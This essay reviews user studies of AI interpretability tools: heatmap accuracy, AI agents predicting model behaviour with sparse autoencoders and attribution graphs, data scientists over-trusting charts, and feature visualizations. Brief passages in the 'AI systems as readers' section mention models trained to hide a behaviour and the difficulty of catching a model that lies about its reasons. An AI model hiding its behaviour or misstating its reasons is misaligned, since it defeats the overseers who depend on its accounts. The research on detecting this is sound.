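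For performance, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, gives two formulas:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

debugging utility = P(error fixed with explanation) − P(error fixed without it)

P stands for probability. If 14 of 20 engineers fix a fault with a picture and 11 of 20 fix it without one, the debugging utility is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. Both formulas need a group that works without the picture, which many studies lack.

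### Heatmaps of known accuracy

Researchers usually assume that a more faithful explanation gives people a better understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 200 people. Participants saw a series of wavy curves and predicted which of two classes an AI would assign to each. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that supposedly determined the AI's decision.

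Baer and colleagues used no real AI. They made each curve from random fluctuations and added a peak for one class or a valley for the other. Because they knew where the peak or valley was, they could shift the heatmap to cover exactly 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right region. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

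| Heatmap's overlap with the right region | Correct predictions | Participants who said they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

Participants got 63% right with 85% overlap, but the experiment was too small to show whether that is really worse than 69%. At 70% overlap, performance fell almost to chance, yet two-fifths of the participants who saw those heatmaps still felt they understood the AI. Participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated with their performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then weakly.

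Even with a perfect heatmap, many participants stayed near chance. Of the 51 people who saw one, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could say that the AI detected peaks and valleys. The other 11 may have found the rule hard to put into words, or may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the rule. Every participant had a heatmap of some kind, so the experiment compares good heatmaps with bad ones and does not measure whether having a heatmap is better than having none.

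Attribution scores can also let people predict the output without knowing how the inputs affect it. Participants in *CoAX* (2026) saw scores drawn as coloured bars and learned that the AI would choose whichever label had the larger total. This works because many methods produce scores that add up to the output minus a baseline. Participants often looked only at the longest bars. When the bars were absent, they tried to remember the bars from similar cases. Some people stopped using the bars because following them sometimes led to wrong predictions.

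### AI systems as readers

In 2026 several groups gave explanations to AI systems instead of people. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, began with odd behaviour in ordinary use. For example, in 26 of 30 answers, the open model Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for a line of code that picks a random number. Renaming the two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced that to 1 in 30.

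An AI agent then received the original conversation and a proposed edit such as this one, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use a tool that describes a model's activations in words, such as a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. None of the three tools that Karvonen and colleagues tried improved the predictions of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

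The descriptions usually included both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. One tool's descriptions did so for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The same kinds of tools had helped agents in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to hide a particular behaviour. These tools may therefore be better at revealing deliberately hidden behaviour than at explaining ordinary mistakes.

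Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agents run the edited prompt, since that would have given them the answer. An engineer with access to the model can run edited prompts, so a good explanation mainly saves the engineer time by suggesting which edits to try.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) included attribution graphs in a similar test. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each copy followed its own hidden rule based on one to four of the facts. An AI agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest.

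| What the model said about its own rule | What helped the agent |
|---|---|
| The truth | Asking the model worked at least as well as any tool |
| Nothing, or a false rule | Gradient-based attribution added 3 to 5 percentage points |

Neither circuit tracing, the method behind attribution graphs, nor sparse autoencoders gave a reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient scores mostly reflected which facts affected the decision, while the other tools' outputs mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt. The rules were much simpler than those a real model is likely to follow, so the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use these tools to catch a model that lies about its reasons. But the agents saw only ten cases and could not change features inside the model, as Ameisen and colleagues did to test their graphs.

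AI systems have done better at the tedious work of labelling graphs. Ameisen and colleagues had to group similar features by hand. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model form the groups from descriptions of the features. On 100 two-step questions about capitals, like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate step 97 times. By automated measures, its groups were as easy to interpret as those made by people. Patel and colleagues then had it label 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and used an AI judge to pick out the interesting ones for human review.

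*ADAG* (2026) automates the whole process, from tracing a circuit to checking the interpretation. It reproduced an earlier study of state capitals and found groups of features that made a version of Llama 3.1 give harmful medical advice. Both projects show that AI can replace much of the human labour, but an interpretation that matches human labels may not predict what the model will do next.

### Over-trust among data scientists

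People who build models for a living can also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used charts of a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. The other five used SHAP charts of a model made of decision trees.

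The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One who accepted it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems the study covered but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

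Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and considered the model just as ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents gave the model a high readiness rating.

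When asked what the score axis meant on a chart explaining a single prediction, only 5.6% of participants described it accurately, and more than half showed no understanding of it. Some participants in the earlier sessions had trusted the tools simply because they were popular and publicly available.

The survey measured people's sense of understanding and how accurately they read the charts. It had no group without charts, so it can't show whether people would have judged the model better or worse without them. The charts' design mattered, because people who saw the additive model's curves read them more accurately than those who saw SHAP charts.

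### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model that used either two inputs or eight. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same in all versions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

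In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw two coefficients were best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw all eight coefficients of a model did worst, below even those who saw none.

The test of error detection used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it predicted far too high a price. Everyone who used the model guessed too high, but those who could see the coefficients corrected the prediction less than those who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

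People who could see the coefficients, including the $350,000 one, were worse at noticing the problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In their last experiment, they added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and this disadvantage essentially disappeared.

Performance therefore includes at least two abilities, and a display can improve one while harming the other. An explanation that helps a doctor predict a network's output might make it harder for the doctor to notice when that output is wrong. The experiments used coefficients rather than drawings of a network, but a diagram with dozens of lines could plausibly be at least as distracting as eight numbers.

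The number of inputs shown also matters for only some tasks. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), people used attribution scores to judge which of two models was more accurate. Showing them fewer inputs made no detectable difference.

### Pictures of what a node detects

Circuit diagrams depend on knowing what each node detects. Voss and colleagues used generated images, called feature visualizations, to label the nodes of InceptionV1. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much people learn about the same network from such images.

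They studied units, each of which is a set of nodes that look for the same pattern in different parts of an image. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. In the main experiment, which had ten participants, the results were:

| Images shown as a guide | Correct choices |
|---|---|
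| None | About 50% |
| Generated images | 82% |
| Ordinary photographs | 92% |

The generated images helped, but photographs chosen from an existing collection helped more, and people answered almost four seconds faster with them. The difference was larger in a second experiment with 23 people, who answered correctly 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with generated images. Experts on such networks did no better than other people.

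Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the generated images were, and the average rating was neutral. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that people chose correctly. People can therefore underestimate how much they understand as well as overestimate it.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to test whether larger networks are easier to interpret. More than 1,900 people judged 767 units from nine networks. They did no better with any other network than with InceptionV1, the oldest. InceptionV1 has 6.8 million weights, and the largest network has 89 million. With photographs as a guide, people were right about 80% of the time for every network.

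That figure comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were those from a large collection that activated the unit most and least. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also tried slightly less extreme photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell nearly to chance when generated images were the guide.

This matters for circuit diagrams because most images activate a unit only moderately. A label such as "car detector" may correctly describe the unit's strongest responses but explain little about what it does the rest of the time.

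### Experts who use a tool for weeks

The designers of visualization tools usually run much smaller tests. *NeuralVis* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that draws a trained network in three dimensions and compares its activations for two inputs. Ten master's students in software engineering had an hour to complete four tasks, such as describing the network's layers and pointing out which features determined its output. All ten finished, and they said that comparing activations was critical to their analysis.

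No one did the tasks without the program, so the study can't show that it helped. Students marked some filters (the network's pattern detectors) as important and others as useless, and Zhang and colleagues took this as proof that the program gave the students an intuition for which ones mattered. But the students could have been wrong. The program can switch filters off, which would have been an easy way to check, but the paper does not report using it for that purpose.

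Visualization researchers can reply that their tools are for experts who explore a network over weeks without knowing in advance what they will find, and that a short test with 20 questions and fixed answers can't measure such exploration. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that long-term studies might reveal different behaviour. Their survey also partly supports this reply, because people with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use.

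The best evidence that such pictures help in ways short tests miss comes from case studies. An expert using CNNVis found out why a network had stopped learning, and double clusters on their maps led Rauber and colleagues to a more accurate network. These are gains in performance, and no one could have designed a short test for the discoveries beforehand.

Other evidence for such tools is weaker. The professional data scientists who tried *Gamut*, an interactive program for exploring models, asked to use it in their own work. That is a good sign, but it shows that they liked the program, not that they understood the models better. The evaluation of ActiVis consisted of one-hour sessions, so it provides no more evidence about long-term use than the experiments do.

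Case studies also leave out failures. Researchers choose which cases to publish and rarely count the hours users spent on meaningless patterns. A single success can also mislead. Streeter's network trained faster after he removed two nodes, and this would have looked like strong evidence for NVIS if he had not found a bug in his drawing code.

A fair test of the reply would give the tool to half of a group of engineers for several weeks, have all of them work on networks with known faults, and compare how many faults each half fixed. None of the case studies included this comparison. They show that an expert can find a real fault with a picture, but not how often that happens or whether the same expert would have found it with a simple table.
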